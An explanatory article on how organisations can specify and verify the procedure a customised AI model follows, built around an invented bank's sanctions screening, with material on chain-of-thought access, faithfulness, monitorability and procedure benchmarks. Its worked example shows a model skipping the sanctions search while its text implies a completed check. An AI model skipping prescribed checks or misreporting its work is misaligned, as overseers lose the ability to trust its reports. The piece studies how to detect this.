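# Specifying, testing and vetting the reasoning process of customised AI models

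## What a customised model is and what "reasoning process" can mean

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others build general models this way. A customised model is a general model that an organisation has adapted to its own work, such as sorting insurance claims or reviewing contracts, through instructions, surrounding software or further training.

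An organisation that gives a job to a model often already has a procedure for it, such as a standard operating procedure, that sets out the steps, checks and decision rules for a kind of case. The method matters as well as the result, because staff may have to defend a decision to a customer or regulator, and a sound method should also work on unusual cases that nobody thought to test. So the organisation may want the model to reach its decisions by following the procedure, and may want evidence that it does.

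A bank that opens accounts for businesses might have a set procedure for each applicant. It confirms that the company is registered, identifies its owners, searches for their names on sanctions lists (official lists of people and firms the bank is legally barred from dealing with), and then decides. Whether the bank can get a model to follow this procedure, and can tell whether it has, depends on how the bank customises the model, what the developer lets the bank see, and what the bank means by the model's "process", a word that covers several different things.

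### From prompt to answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. For a prompt $x$ and an output of $n$ tokens, the probability of the whole output is

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

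Reasoning models, which the main developers now sell for difficult work, write out their reasoning before the answer. This written reasoning is also called the chain of thought or reasoning trace. The model generates both parts in the same way, token by token. The reasoning can help because it is already in the text when the network computes the answer. *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model first writes a few lines of Euclid's algorithm, ending in 21, and then writes the answer for the user. Harder problems take far more reasoning, and OpenAI puts the range for its models at a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

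Models can also call tools. The model generates a request, such as a query to a company register. Outside software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model then continues generating. It can write more reasoning between calls.

Repeated runs differ mainly because the software usually draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Even if the most likely token had a 99.9% chance at every position, a run of 1,000 tokens would pick the most likely token every time in only about 37% of cases. Once two runs differ by a single token, every later probability is based on different text, and the runs can end up with different wording, tool calls or verdicts. Hosted services add a little more variation because the rounding in the arithmetic can depend on how a server groups incoming requests.

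All of this is avoidable. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, ran an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters) twice on a set of code-analysis tasks and got identical texts on every case. Someone who runs the model on their own machines can hold the conditions fixed, but a customer of a hosted service has much less control over them.

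### Ways of customising a model

The easiest way to customise a model is to write instructions. The bank puts its four steps into the prompt, before each applicant's details. This leaves the network unchanged, and the bank can revise the text in an afternoon. But instructions only shift the probabilities of what the model writes next. It can skip a check that the prompt prescribes, and experimenters have measured how often this happens. OpenAI advises customers that its reasoning models usually work best with a clear goal, strong constraints and a defined output, "without prescribing every intermediate step". That advice is about the quality of results, and a bank with a legal duty to search sanctions lists will prescribe that step regardless.

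Software can control the order of work instead of leaving it to the model. An ordinary program can query the company register, the ownership records and the sanctions lists, then pass the results to the model for the final judgement. Alternatively, the model can call the tools, and the program can refuse any approval without a search result in the log. Some developers also offer a setting that forces the model to call a named tool. Anthropic does not support this setting on several of its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, so a bank using those models would have its own program run the search. Where the setting does work, the response starts with the tool call, with no written reasoning before it. Customers can also buy products that check tool calls. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), its policy engine compares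 an agent's tool calls with policies the customer has set, and since October it has also covered agents built on other companies' models.

Supervised fine-tuning changes the network itself. The organisation supplies examples that pair an input with the desired output, and training adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) to bring its predictions closer to those outputs. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The customer also chooses the size of an adapter, a small set of trainable parameters that sits on top of the original model. Whether the training teaches a procedure depends on what the examples contain. If the bank's examples pair applications with verdicts, they train the model to give verdicts but do not show it the sanctions search. In guidance from December 2025, Google Cloud suggested turning a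 model's reasoning off, or to its lowest level, for tuned tasks, to improve performance and save money. A bank that took this advice would have little or no written reasoning to examine afterwards.

Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the example answers with a grader, which is a program or second model that scores each response. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes how the platform samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The responses to a prompt need to differ, because if they were identical there would be no better one to reinforce.

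OpenAI's worked example is close to the bank's problem. The model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy with a verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. The score is

$$0.5 \times \text{verdict} + 0.5 \times \text{explanation},$$

where the first term is 1 if the verdict matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise, and the second is a mark between 0 and 1 from another model that compares the explanation with the policy and a reference text. Both terms look only at the finished output. The training nevertheless reinforces the chain of thought that came before a high-scoring response, good or bad. OpenAI warns about this: where a lucky guess can earn reward, a model "can get the right answer with an incorrect reasoning process", and the company's remedy is to reframe the task so that guessing is harder. Approving or declining a business account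 is a choice between two options, and most applicants deserve approval, so it is a very guessable task. The bank could write a grader that also inspects the tool calls, or use process supervision, which is training that rewards individual reasoning steps and not only the final answer.

Finally, an organisation can download an open-weight model and train it in-house by any of these methods. It then holds the weights, decides when to change them, and pays for the hardware and the specialists.

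### What the developers offered in late 2026

Every major hosted model supports instructions and tool calling. Further training is harder to get, and OpenAI is phasing it out. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, fine-tuning closed on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning worked only with o4-mini, and the same page set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for that model and its fine-tuned version. In April, Microsoft (2026) was still extending o4-mini training to more regions of its own cloud. OpenAI also set 30 November as the end date for Agent Builder, its tool for sequencing multi-step work, and pointed users to its programming kit instead.

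Google has moved the other way, but only with its lighter models. Supervised fine-tuning became generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Flash-Lite models on 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Google Cloud's announcements of its Gemini 4 models that autumn don't list tuning as a capability. *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, from Google Cloud, describes reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite through a beta interface. Customers write their own reward function and train at either a minimal or a high level of reasoning. Google Cloud's recommended uses include following intricate instructions where correctness means passing a set of checks, which fairly describes the bank's job.

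As of April 2026, Anthropic did not offer fine-tuning through its interface for developers, and told interested customers to ask their contact at the company. It had earlier let customers fine-tune one small model on Amazon's cloud, according to its *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*. Without a private arrangement, a bank starting in December 2026 would therefore customise the newest models of all three developers through instructions and software. To train a model, it would use one of Google's Flash models or an open-weight model. It could train an open-weight model without buying hardware, since Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes hosted training for Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models. To pass on multi-step reasoning, Google Cloud recommends distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output.

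### A correct approval without the sanctions search

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield Joinery, applies for an account. The bank has put its procedure in the prompt and given the model three search tools. The run goes like this:

| Prescribed step | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Confirm registration | Register query; company active |
| Identify the owners | Ownership query; two people, half each |
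| Search sanctions lists | No query |
| Decide | "Approve. Registration and ownership confirmed, no sanctions concerns." |

A compliance officer later searches for both names and finds no match. The approval was correct. Did the model follow the process?

If "process" means the procedure, it is what the bank prescribed, which includes the search whether or not a model runs it. The action record logs which tools the model called, in what order and with what inputs, and it shows that the search never ran. The bank's own software writes this log, so the bank need not take the model's text on trust. But the log records only tool calls, and some steps of a procedure are judgements that involve no tool, such as deciding whether a holding company's ownership is suspiciously tangled.

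The written reasoning could easily lead to the opposite answer. It might contain the sentence "neither owner appears on a sanctions list", which happens to be true and reads like the report of a completed check. Someone who graded the run from the text alone would probably pass it.

The remaining sense of "reasoning process" is the internal computation, the numerical activity in the network that produced both the written reasoning and the answer. The approval may have rested on a clean registration and two ordinary-looking names, but even a complete log would not establish that. If the model did carry out the search in a second run and found no match, it might still have given the same approval had there been a match, in which case the search made no difference. The bank could test for this by giving the model a false match and checking whether the verdict changes.

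The Larkfield approval is therefore a correct answer but not a grounded one. A grounded answer is a correct answer from a run whose record shows, by a stated measure, that the model carried out the prescribed steps. Adherence is the degree to which a run carried out the procedure, also by a stated measure. On a simple count of steps, this run scores three out of four. Output consistency means giving the same or equally correct answers when a case is repeated or reworded. Reasoning consistency means deciding by the same procedure and on the same grounds across repeated runs and comparable cases. If ten runs on Larkfield all end in approval, the model shows output consistency, but it may lack reasoning consistency because some runs may have included the search and others not.

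### Four tiers of access

How much of this the bank can examine depends on its access. Li and colleagues sort what an observer might see into four tiers, ordered by closeness to the model's computation. Tier I is the computation itself, meaning the activations (the numbers passing through the network) and the causal pathways among them. Tier II is the written reasoning exactly as the model generated it. Tier III is a processed version of that reasoning, such as a summary that the provider releases instead. Tier IV is the explanation that users see in an interface or report.

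Each move away from Tier I can lose information or add distortion. A summary may drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction in the raw text, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A user-facing explanation may distort the reasoning more, because its makers can shape it for clarity, company policy or persuasion. In the Larkfield case, the raw text might have included "no search yet, but these names look fine", the summary "reviewed the owners and found no concerns", and the explanation "all checks passed". Li and colleagues argue that these losses can occur but do not measure them, and their experiments use only Tiers I and II.

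They also warn that access to a model's written reasoning does not guarantee faithfulness or monitorability. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can detect a given property of a model's behaviour from the available evidence. Their experiments test the two separately.

The large hosted services stop at Tier III. OpenAI does not release raw reasoning tokens but provides a summary on request. Google returns summaries of Gemini's raw thoughts. Anthropic uses a different model from the one the customer is using to write the summary. No setting returns the raw text, and the newest models return no reasoning text by default. Even the lines of Euclid's algorithm in Anthropic's example are a summary. Anthropic maintains that its summaries preserve the key ideas. This is a problem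 for a bank, because an admission that the model skipped a check may not count as a key idea. There have been exceptions. In January 2026, AWS's *Extended thinking* directed customers who wanted the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to their account team.

Asking a model to include its internal reasoning in the answer is a poor way round this. Anthropic cautions that several recent models may refuse such requests. Any text they do return is a Tier IV explanation, however candid it sounds.

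Open weights remove the restriction. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* deals with the company's open-weight model, which gives whoever runs it the raw reasoning that OpenAI withholds from users of its hosted models. Access therefore depends far more on who runs the model than on how it was customised. A customer who fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers changes its weights but does not receive a copy of them.

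| Way of customising | Tiers open to the organisation | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to a hosted model | III (where offered) and IV | Steps may be missing from the run |
| Software around a hosted model | III (where offered) and IV | A forced tool call may come with no reasoning |
| Supervised fine-tuning of a hosted model | III (where offered) and IV | Reasoning may be off or minimal |
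| Reinforcement fine-tuning of a hosted model | III (where offered) and IV | The grader may score only the output |
| Open-weight model, trained and run in-house | I to IV | Reading Tier I takes specialist methods |

The tiers rank views of the model's reasoning, so they don't include the action record, which covers events. The bank can keep an action record under every arrangement in the table, provided that the tool calls pass through software it controls. For Larkfield, that record is enough to reveal the missing search, even if the bank sees none of the model's reasoning.

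## What identical answers can and cannot show about reasoning

Suppose the bank had kept no log and had only the verdicts from ten runs on Larkfield Joinery. All ten were approvals, and a compliance officer has confirmed that approval is right. The bank still could not conclude that the model has a settled way of deciding these cases, even after another hundred approvals of Larkfield.

### One set of answers, many procedures

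Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The obvious guess is that it hands back whatever number it receives. For the input 6, however, it returns 126, because its rule is

$$(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5)+n.$$

The product is zero for each of the first five inputs, so five successful predictions gave no warning of the sixth result. The trick is general. If a rule $f$ fits the results of $k$ tests at $x_1,\dots,x_k$, then so does

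$$g(x)=f(x)+c\,(x-x_1)(x-x_2)\cdots(x-x_k)$$

for every value of $c$. Finitely many tests always leave open what the machine will do elsewhere.

Testing every possible input would close that gap but still not reveal the procedure. Replacing the final $+n$ in the computer's rule with $+(2n-n)$ leaves the output the same for every $n$, but a machine that runs the altered rule must also double a number and then subtract. Cognitive scientists, using Zenon Pylyshyn's terms, call two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* (Dawson, 2022) explains that they are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations.

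*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes an extreme case of weak equivalence. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines programmers listing every conversation in which one party's replies make sense, and a machine that stores the list. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the questioner replies, it narrows the list to conversations that match the whole exchange so far and picks again. The machine can talk sensibly about anything for an hour just by looking up replies. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit it displays belongs to the programmers.

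Block was arguing against the view that a capacity to respond sensibly to anything is enough for intelligence. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. The bank does not need to settle that dispute, because its concern is only that a machine could answer as a thinking person would by looking up its answers.

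Nobody could build Block's machine. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{400}$ strings of 100 words, and although most are gibberish, there would still be too many sensible ones for any computer to store. The bank needs a far smaller table. If the registration check, the ownership check and the sanctions search each have two possible results, eight rows cover every combination. That table carries out the bank's decision rule correctly as long as it receives real search results. A table that lists company names with a verdict beside each would give the same answers for those companies, but it would have no answer for a new applicant.

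A language model can come close to working like the table of names. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning from two other routes to a right answer. These are memorisation, the near-exact retrieval of text the model has seen, and what they call comprehension, which works by learned association. In their example, a multiple-choice question says that Sammy "wanted to go to where the people were", and a model can pick the right answer just by linking "people" with "populated areas". They also suggest that familiarity changes how a model solves a problem. After three school maths problems of a certain type, it may still need to work out the fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next one largely by habit. If the bank tests a fine-tuned model on applications from the model's training examples, it will mostly be testing the model's memory.

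### Evidence that narrows the candidates

Psychologists have the same difficulty with people and have found some ways around it. Dawson describes three kinds of evidence that Pylyshyn recommended: which problems the system finds hard, what mistakes it makes, and what intermediate states it passes through.

Saul Sternberg's memory experiments in the 1960s show how varying a problem's difficulty can reveal the procedure used to solve it. People memorised a list of up to six digits, then saw a single digit and reported whether it was on the list. Someone who scans the whole list every time and someone who stops at the first match will give identical answers. But when the digit is on the list, a person who stops early checks about half the list on average, so their response times for "yes" should rise with list length about half as steeply as those for "no". Sternberg found that both rose equally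 steeply, which suggests that people kept scanning after they had found the digit.

Buller doubts that timing, mistakes or think-aloud reports reveal much about which procedure a system follows. An algorithm takes time only when a physical system runs it, and one system may run it much faster than another. Mistakes don't help to choose between two procedures that would both produce them. People who think aloud may be guessing at their mental steps. Buller cites experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people who had only read a description of the task predicted the same steps that the participants reported. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon countered that people can report accurately on slow, deliberate thinking while they are doing it, and Buller regards the evidence as inconclusive.

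With a customised model, the bank can try all three. Response time on a hosted service is a poor guide because it varies with load, but the number of reasoning tokens gives a rough idea of effort if the provider reports it. If the model uses no more tokens on a company with six layers of ownership than on Larkfield, it probably isn't tracing the owners. If its wrong approvals all involve people with common English names, it is probably judging by name. For intermediate states, the bank may have the model's written reasoning, which is open to the same doubts as a think-aloud report. It may also have something Sternberg lacked, an action record, which doesn't depend on the model's account of itself.

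Testers can also change the situation and see which regularities persist. Pylyshyn's *What is Cognitive Science?* describes a sealed box that emits electrical blips. A double blip usually comes before a single one, but the order reverses after a certain long-short pattern. An observer could build a model that predicts all this and still know almost nothing about how the box works. The box is transmitting English in Morse code. The single blip is *e*, the double blip is *i* and the long-short pattern is *c*, so the regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box transmits French or German instead, the regularity disappears, even though the wiring is the same.

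A long run of correct verdicts may likewise reflect the mix of applicants more than the model's reasoning. Suppose one applicant in 500 is on a sanctions list, and a model never searches the lists but gets everything else right. On 200 randomly chosen applications, it has a 67% chance ($0.998^{200}$) of making no mistakes. One planted application from an ordinary-looking company whose owner is on a sanctions list would reveal that the model skips the search.

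### Four combinations of answer and grounds

The grounds of a verdict are the considerations that decide it, such as whether an owner appears on a sanctions list. When the bank compares two runs, their answers may match or differ, and so may their grounds. We can fill in the table by imagining a second applicant, Pellgate Joinery, which is identical to Larkfield except that one of its owners, Susan Clarke, is on a sanctions list.

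| | Same grounds | Different grounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer** | Two runs search the lists, find no match and approve Larkfield | Two runs approve Larkfield, one after a clear search and the other because the names look ordinary |
| **Different answer** | One run searches and approves Larkfield; another searches and declines Pellgate | One run searches and approves Larkfield; another declines it because of its address |

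The bank wants the model to give different answers for Larkfield and Pellgate on the same grounds. Different answers can also be right for a single company. If a government adds one of Larkfield's owners to its list on Wednesday, Thursday's run should reverse Tuesday's answer. Studies that measure consistency across repeated runs therefore have to hold the facts fixed, or they will penalise a model for correctly changing its answer.

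When runs reach the same answer for different reasons, the verdicts alone don't show it. One run approves Larkfield because the search found no match, and another approves it because the names look ordinary. At Pellgate, Susan Clarke has an ordinary name but the search finds a match, so the first run declines the company and the second approves it. The runs were already using incompatible tests when they agreed on Larkfield, which happened to pass both.

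The bank learns more from disagreement than from agreement. If the facts and the procedure together determine the verdict, two runs given the same facts cannot both follow the procedure and reach different verdicts. If two such runs disagreed about Larkfield, the bank would know that at least one had gone wrong, but not which one. This inference is weaker where a procedure leaves room for judgement. Two careful compliance officers might disagree about whether a company's ownership is suspiciously complicated without either breaking a rule.

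The bank needs both the logs and the false-match test to place a pair of runs in the table, because a model can run a search and then answer without using the result.

### Trusting a process nobody can inspect

A customer who can't see how a model works may still have good reason to trust it. Under process reliabilism, a theory Alvin Goldman put forward in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to understand the process or know that it is reliable. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) repeats Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but an unreliable machine can only make a good cup by luck.

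Whether the Larkfield approval was luck depends on what counts as the machine. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed it in a 1998 paper. Any particular event is an instance of many types of process, each with its own success rate, and reliabilism needs a way to choose among them.

Suppose that 1% of applicants have a listed owner, and that the model skips the search at random in 5% of runs but is otherwise perfect. This model, which produced the Larkfield approval, is right 99.95% of the time overall. The approval came from a run without a search, and such runs are right 99% of the time. Runs without a search are always right when the applicant's owners are on no list, as was the case for Larkfield. The bank most needs a fourth figure, the model's accuracy on applicants who do have a listed owner. This is only 95%, because the model approves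 the one in twenty whose search it skips.

Unlike a philosopher, who has to find a principled way to choose the description, the bank can choose one to suit its purpose, as long as it does so before seeing the results. The bank would name the model version, the prompt, the tools and the kinds of applicant, and it would report listed owners separately.

Durán and Formanek adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations, which go through too many steps for a person to check. Under their computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. Unlike Goldman, they also require anyone who relies on a method for establishing reliability to be able to give reasons for trusting that method. This requirement suits a bank, which may have to defend its confidence in the model to others. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational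 Results*, which builds on their theory, argues that people with a stake in a system can't just assume its results are correct, because errors may have serious moral and legal consequences.

The theory draws on four sources of reliability, and each has a counterpart in vetting a model:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that a program correctly carries out the intended mathematical model, and validation compares its results with the world. The bank could verify from the logs that runs include the prescribed searches, and validate by asking compliance officers to rework a sample of cases.
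- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers see whether differently built models agree. Durán and Formanek follow Michael Weisberg in requiring changes to a model's structure and not only to its settings, so ten runs of one model don't qualify. Putting the same cases to another developer's model would come closer, although both might have learned the same shortcut.
- **A history of successes and failures.** The bank can build one up, but part of it lapses whenever the developer replaces the model.
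- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak by itself, since experts can be idiosyncratic.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to machine learning and holds that high accuracy is not enough. He discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on more than 1,850 ID photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". He reports that it was right about 95% of the time. To rule out overfitting, Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. They also changed the network's architecture and retrained it on the real labels, and its accuracy stayed high.

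Durán still holds that the network classifying someone as a criminal does not justify believing that they are one. What counts as criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which cannot be read from a face. He distinguishes output accuracy, which concerns the final answer, from procedural accuracy, which concerns carrying out the steps and keeping to the method. His own criteria are a system's technical performance, how well it incorporates the relevant scientific knowledge, and whether the relevant communities accept it after debate and attempts at replication.

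None of this requires access to the internal computation, so a customer who sees only a summary of the model's reasoning could use it. It supports trust in the model's verdicts as a class, but the bank cannot learn from it why the model approved Larkfield.

### Exact rules or open-ended search

What the bank should look for also depends on what counts as reasoning. Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, a position paper, define it as a process of selecting and applying rules. At each step $t$ the reasoner has beliefs $B_t$, evidence $E_t$ and a set of rules $R_t$, and a rule produces the next belief:

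$$B_{t+1}=r(B_t,E_{t+1}),\qquad r\in R_t.$$

A step is valid only if the reasoner produces it by applying such a rule exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". A "reasoning zombie" is a system that produces reasoning-like output without meeting this condition.

By that standard, the Larkfield run went wrong when the model formed the new belief "No sanctions concerns". The bank's rule for reaching that belief takes search results as evidence, and there were none, so the rule cannot have produced it. Lawrence and Maasch also distinguish validity from soundness, which requires true premises as well. A model that searched an out-of-date sanctions list and correctly applied the rule to what it found would reason validly but not soundly.

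Validity is a weak requirement. Lawrence and Maasch accept that a system could pick its rules at random, or always pick the rule that changes nothing, and still reason validly. Two people with conflicting moral principles could also reason validly and reach opposite conclusions, provided that each applies their own principles exactly. Even Block's machine might reason validly, with "return a stored reply that fits" as its only rule. The bank therefore gains little from asking whether a model reasons validly in general. It has to write down its own rules and check whether the model applied them.

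Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as search. From an input $x$, the system moves through a series of states,

$$s_1=f_1(x),\quad s_2=f_2(s_1),\quad \dots,\quad s_k=f_k(s_{k-1}),$$

and stops at the first state that meets a condition $H(x,s_k)=1$. What matters is that the choice of each step, and the point at which the system stops, depend on what it has found so far. A fixed sequence of operations doesn't count, however long it is. They connect this to a limit on transformers, the usual network design for language models. A single pass through a transformer has a fixed depth, so it is not expected to handle problems whose required depth grows with the input. Writing out intermediate steps gets round the limit, but only if nobody fixes the number of steps in advance.

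For Larkfield, the bank's procedure needs no search in this sense, because one query finds both owners, who hold half the company each. Another applicant might belong to a second company, which belongs to a trust whose beneficiaries include a third company. To identify the owners, the model must follow each chain until it reaches a person, and nobody knows beforehand how many queries that will take. A protocol that permits exactly three ownership queries will fail on some applicants. One that requires the model to continue until every chain ends in a named person will handle them, at least where the records exist, and it should send the rest to a human.

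Lawrence and Maasch also allow a reasoner to have a stopping rule and a way of choosing rules, but they place both outside the reasoning process and hold that validity doesn't depend on them. For Nwadike and colleagues, these are what make a process reasoning. A written procedure can draw on both views by fixing the required checks and the stopping condition while leaving the route open. Two runs might then trace an ownership structure in different orders, with different numbers of queries, and still show reasoning consistency that a line-by-line comparison of their logs would miss.

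### When only the answer matters

Some people will say that how a model reached its answers doesn't matter if the answers are right. Lawrence and Maasch consider a version of this objection, that consistently high scores make the underlying process a lesser concern. Their reply begins "Sometimes yes, sometimes no".

The objection is strong where someone can check each answer independently and easily. Lean, for example, is software that checks mathematical proofs step by step. If Lean accepts a model's proof, someone should still confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. After that, whether the model found the proof through insight, brute force or copying has no bearing on whether the theorem is true. But a proof is an unusual kind of output because it contains the grounds for its conclusion, which the bare answer "true" does not.

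The objection also has force when two procedures agree on every possible input. Flanagan was willing to accept both the $+n$ rule and the $+(2n-n)$ rule as explanations of his computer. Buller replies that these explanations are incompatible because they imply different intermediate states in the computer. He is right about explanation, but a customer who only wants the numbers could use a machine that follows either rule.

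The bank is in a weaker position, because an approval contains only a verdict. To check Larkfield's approval, the compliance officer had to search the sanctions lists, the step the model had skipped. Checking every approval this way would cost the bank much of what it hoped to save. Without the check, the bank might discover a wrong approval only months later, after money had moved through the account. Lawrence and Maasch give similar reasons for distrusting test scores when cases are rare, when someone is trying to fool the system, or when conditions differ from those of the test. If the law requires the bank to give reasons for its decision, a correct verdict alone won't meet that requirement.

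Psychologists have tested whether judging people's reasoning process also improves their answers, by making them answer either for how they reach a judgement or for how accurate it proves to be. The results are mixed, and the parallel with models is loose because people may work differently when they expect to explain themselves. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996) asked people for probability estimates. Those who had to answer for their procedure gave better-calibrated estimates, meaning their stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. Accountability for outcomes made the estimates noisier.

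*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people learned to predict a quantity from several cues. Process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability when the cues' effects added together. The advantage disappeared when the effect of one cue depended on another, because people then did better by remembering similar past cases than by working out a rule.

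In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be accountable for their process, their outcomes, both or neither. The outcome group was more accurate than the process group, and the gap grew over time. The process group was better at sharing knowledge that helped others forecast. The group accountable for both was more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

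## Experiments on stating a procedure and on enforcing it

An experienced compliance officer could work from the bank's four-step prompt, but nobody could use it to grade a model's run fairly. The four steps don't settle whether a model breaks the procedure if it searches the sanctions lists for only one of two owners, or if it finds a name that nearly matches and approves anyway.

As remedies, researchers have tried making the text of the procedure more exact and moving control of the steps from the model to ordinary software. Almost all their evidence comes from the action record and has little bearing on written reasoning or internal computation.

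### What a testable procedure has to fix

The bank first has to define what completes each step. "Search the sanctions lists" could become "search for every person the ownership query returns". The bank also has to fix the order of steps wherever order matters. The search must come after the ownership query and before any approval, but the register query can come at any point before approval. The bank has to specify which lists to search and how recent the copies must be, and set thresholds, such as the share of a company that makes someone an owner and how close two names must be to count as a match. It has to define what the model should do after each possible result, including an error from the search tool. It also has to specify when the model should stop tracing a chain of ownership and when it should pass the case to a human.

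Excluded considerations are harder to test. The bank may want the model to ignore an applicant's address or how ordinary the owners' names look, but a log can't show that it did. The bank would have to submit pairs of applications that differ only in the address and check that the verdict stays the same.

Human procedures often leave such things out, because staff fill the gaps from experience. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a patient-registration procedure at a Texas health centre. Under step 4, "All insurance coverage (primary, secondary and tertiary) must be verified", preferably three to seven days before the appointment, and staff may repeat the check on the day. Under step 6, staff must verify insurance information before the patient checks in. Neither step explains how to verify insurance or why there are two checks. An experienced clerk probably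 knows whether a single check five days ahead also satisfies step 6, but a model doesn't, and neither does a person marking its run.

SOP-Bench is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, that Amazon researchers designed to reproduce such difficulties. In 2025, two kinds of agent (models that work through a task by calling tools) averaged 27% and 48% on it. Claude 4 Opus, which newer models have since replaced, scored 72% on a revised version with more than 2,000 tasks (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026). Not all of the rise came from better models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 48% in 2025 to 65% on the revised benchmark with a reworked agent.

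The choice of tools also belongs in the specification. Nandi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 21% of tasks on a video-annotation procedure when it had 26 tools, and in 37% when it had only the six it needed. Models can struggle to follow even a complete procedure. *SOP-Maze*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, reports this difficulty, which it calls "route blindness", as one kind of error on 397 test cases built from 23 complex business procedures.

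### The same rule in five forms

The bank could write its sanctions rule in any of these ways:

| Form | The sanctions rule |
|---|---|
| Prose | Check the owners against the sanctions lists before approving. |
| Prose with keywords | You MUST call the sanctions search once for each owner. You MUST NOT approve if any search returns a match. |
| State machine | Once the owners are known, only the search tool is available. "No match" leads to the decision, "match" to a human. |
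| Constraint graph | Approval requires: company registered AND (owners identified THEN owners searched). |
| Contract over events | No approval may occur until a search has occurred. |

The keywords come from RFC 2119, a 1997 document that fixed their meaning for internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY an option. Capitalising these words achieves little by itself. The Texas procedure already contains "must", "should", "may" and "shall", and is still unclear. Schabert and Peters (2026) found in *One Step at a Time* that inserting keywords made a negligible difference in early trials. Their effective version also named the exact tool and inputs for each step, the decision thresholds and how to handle unusual cases.

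A constraint graph records which checks an action depends on. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentOrca*, use four basic patterns: a single condition, several conditions that must all hold, several of which one is enough, and a chain that the agent must verify in order. If $r_i$ is 1 when condition $i$ holds and 0 when it doesn't, a function $\phi$ gives the permission for the action:

$$r=\phi(r_1,\dots,r_M),\qquad \phi:\{0,1\}^M\to\{0,1\}.$$

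Such a graph makes it easy to generate tests. The researchers switch conditions on and off to create cases in which the right response is to refuse, such as an applicant for a driving test who is old enough but has not passed the knowledge test.

The experiments use the graph only to grade each run. The model gets the rules in prose, while a parallel program contains the same rules in code. A run passes if it broke no constraint, left the database in the right state and made every required check before acting. The last condition catches agents that guess instead of checking. The current version, *SOPBench*, has more than 900 test cases in seven customer-service domains. It is unrelated to Amazon's similarly named SOP-Bench.

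A contract states what may or must happen over a whole sequence of events. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write theirs in temporal logic, where $\mathsf{U}$ means "until" and $\mathsf{G}$ means "always". In that notation the bank's rule is

$$(\neg\,\text{approve}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{search})\ \lor\ \mathsf{G}\,\neg\,\text{approve}.$$

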